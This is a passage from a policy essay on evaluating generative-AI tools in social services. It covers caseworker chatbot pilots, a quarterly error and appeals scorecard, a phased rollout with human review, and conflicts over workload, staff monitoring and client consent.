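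Two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics wrote clearly better questions with it. Magesh and colleagues therefore think the tool could make the service more consistent and help inexperienced staff. Two people are too few to establish this, but an agency could test it with its next group of recruits. The trial could not show whether the tool would have led to faster or more accurate decisions for claimants, because the claims were already closed. The researchers leave appeals, waiting times and the number of rounds of questions to future work.

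The Los Angeles pilot came closest to clients because caseworkers used the tool in their normal jobs. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues studied Nava's chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. The study had a comparison group, but the researchers did not assign people to it at random. About 65 per cent of caseworkers with access to the chatbot used it. They entered an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time.

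The chatbot's Net Promoter Score in the pilot, the percentage of people who would recommend it minus the percentage of critics, was 11. Since 40 per cent would recommend it, about 29 per cent were critics. Too few people answered the final survey to show whether the chatbot made the work easier to learn or less stressful. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the research, nonetheless states that the chatbot reduced learning costs. A buyer who read only that summary would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

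Chen and colleagues also advertise a 40 per cent improvement in accuracy. This figure comes from the separate randomised experiment with hypothetical questions, not from the pilot. The project aims to reduce unclaimed benefits in the US, which exceed $228 billion a year, but the published summary does not report whether the caseworkers' clients received more benefits.

Client outcomes are harder to study because they take months to appear and depend on much besides the software. Detecting a change also requires many cases. If an agency gets 10 per cent of its decisions wrong and hopes a tool will reduce this to 7 per cent, it would need about 1,350 cases with the tool and another 1,350 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Several small agencies could run the trial together, with their offices starting to use the tool in random order, and count correct decisions,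 days to payment and successful appeals.

### A scorecard for the agency

Between trials, an agency can follow a small set of measures every quarter. Each of them can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Definition | Data source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | False or missing statements that could change a decision, per 100 saved records | Independent reviewers compare a random sample with recordings and documents | Audio misses what people saw, and the sample may leave out clients who refused recording |
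| Errors caught in review | Share of known errors that reviewers correct | Planted errors in test drafts | Obvious test errors make reviewers look better than they are |
| Review minutes | Median time between opening and approving a draft | Software logs and occasional observation | An open screen does not prove that anyone is reading |
| Override rate | Share of recommendations that workers reject | Case management system | A low rate can mean good software or careless approval |
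| Escalation response time | Time from a trigger to a person's first useful action | Alert log and case record | An automatic reply can stop the clock, and an average hides the longest waits |
| Corrections granted | Share of clients' requests that lead to a change | Log of requests | A high share means little if few clients have seen their records |
| Appeals won | Share of decided appeals that clients win, with the number of appeals per 1,000 adverse decisions | Hearing and court records | Many people with a good case never appeal |
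| Results by language and disability | All the other measures, for each group | Needs that clients have agreed to record | Figures for small groups jump around by chance |
| Time with clients | Hours of direct contact per case | Work diaries over several ordinary weeks | Short visits to more clients can raise a worker's total hours, so the agency must divide by cases |

The agency should define what counts as a serious error before launch. Two reviewers could grade the same 50 records separately, then discuss every disagreement until the definition is clear. The agency also needs error figures for both AI-assisted notes and notes that workers write without AI during the same months.

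The source of error data can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose reported errors fall from four per 100 records to two, while the median review time drops from 12 minutes to four. The tool has probably improved if the errors come from an independent sample, but if they come from workers' own reports, staff may have stopped looking for errors.

An agency needs to track the number of appeals as well as their success rate, because a problem may not show in the rate alone. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 benefit cuts and clients win 20 of 50 appeals, a success rate of 40 per cent. It then sends a vaguer letter, and clients win four of ten appeals the next year. The success rate is still 40 per cent, but 40 fewer people appealed.

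An average can also hide poor results for one group. If one client in ten needs an interpreter, the overall rate could be 2 serious errors per 100 records even though the rate for those clients is 6 per 100. A random sample of 200 records would include only about 20 of theirs, too few to show the difference reliably, so the agency should deliberately check more of them. Few employers seem to look for such differences. Of the roughly 14 that answered Rothera and Macdonald's survey, 43 per cent had evaluated the tool's impact and 36 per cent its effect on productivity. Only 7 per cent, apparently one employer, had checked it for bias.

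### Start small, and be ready to go back

An agency can limit the harm from early mistakes by starting with a few cases and checking all of them. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a US non-profit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole, does this with a tool that transcribes and organises meetings. Officers and case managers, called trusted testers, use the tool at work and report problems.

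| Phase | Trusted testers | Human review | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Every output, within two working days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited | Up to 5, working independently | Every output, with an AI evaluator running alongside | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 10 per cent, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
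| 4. General release | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, while AI evaluates everything | None |

Reviewers grade each output by the harm it could do. A "bad" output could lead to the wrong official response, such as a note that a client uses drugs when he said he does not. A "partial" output contains significant mistakes that cause inconvenience, such as a task assigned to the wrong person, and a "good" output has only minor distortions, if any. The tool moves to the next phase when its rates of bad and partial outputs are low enough, and the limits become stricter with each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase, even after general release. People continue to check the AI evaluator because it can miss kinds of error it hasn't been set up to detect.

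This is a sensible model for social services, though Inagaki gives Recidiviz's own account and publishes neither the limits nor the error rates. An agency should decide when to advance by how many records reviewers have checked rather than how many weeks have passed. After four weeks at 20 meetings a week, reviewers could have seen 80 outputs without a bad one, and the true rate of bad outputs could still be almost 4 per cent. They would need about 300 in a row without a bad output to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1 per cent, which would take 15 weeks at the first limit or six at the second.

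The third phase carries the most risk. The limit rises to 200 meetings a week, but people may read only about 20 of the outputs. If the AI evaluator misses two bad outputs a week, reviewers reading a 10 per cent sample would find one about every five weeks. An agency could reduce this risk by still having people check every record that concerns danger, money or an interpreted conversation.

Social services would need other changes too. Recidiviz's own staff review the outputs, but a family in a child protection case has good reason not to want a supplier's employees reading its records. The agency's staff or an independent reviewer should review them instead, which would also keep the supplier from evaluating its own product. Probation meetings usually involve one client and one officer, while a home visit may involve several relatives who disagree, so success in one setting is weak evidence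 of success in the other. Each new use should start again at the first phase, even if the same software has worked well elsewhere, such as when an agency extends a tool from team meetings to interviews with children.

Managers should not cut posts or raise caseloads during the rollout, or the team may be unable to go back a phase.

### When needs conflict

The most common conflict is between careful checking and saving time. Suppose a tool saves a team of ten about 33 hours of writing a week, but checking the drafts takes 20 hours, so the net saving is about 13. A manager who sees only the 33 hours might give every worker one more case. If each case takes two hours a week, the team needs 20 more hours, about seven more than it saved, and the easiest way to make up the difference is to spend less time checking.

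In an English council, elected councillors should decide in public how many serious errors are acceptable and how to use any saved time. In an American state, the head of the agency could decide and answer to the legislature. Neither the supplier nor the person under pressure to clear the backlog should make these decisions alone. Whoever decides should hear from caseworkers and clients first, and should not be able to drop human review of adverse decisions to save money. The agency should not raise caseloads until it has measured how much of the saved time is left after checking.

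The scorecard creates a second conflict, because managers can use figures on review time and overrides to monitor staff. Participants in the English study asked how employers might use such data in appraisals and case allocation, and some employers already use AI to monitor sickness and leave. A worker who knows that her manager ranks people by review minutes may leave drafts open while she does something else. The agency should agree the rules with staff and their unions before it collects any data. It could publish results by team and look at one person's figures only to investigate a specific serious error or to offer help.

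The needs of a disabled worker can also conflict with a client's wish not to be recorded. Many neurodivergent social workers told Rothera and Macdonald that AI had transformed their working lives, and one had repeatedly come close to leaving the profession because of the paperwork. If the client refuses, the worker still should not record in her home. The worker could instead dictate an account after the visit and have the tool turn it into a note. The client's information would still pass through the software, so the worker should explain this and ask whether the client accepts it. If she does not, the employer should provide other support, such as a colleague who types the notes.

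Clients will raise issues that managers wouldn't think to measure. In a small group discussion for the English study, people with experience of services worried that AI would focus on their "deficits" instead of what makes their lives worthwhile. Only one such group took part because the researchers' timetable was too short for the others. An agency should start these conversations months before launch, pay people for their time, and let them add measures to the scorecard, such as whether clients recognise themselves in their notes.
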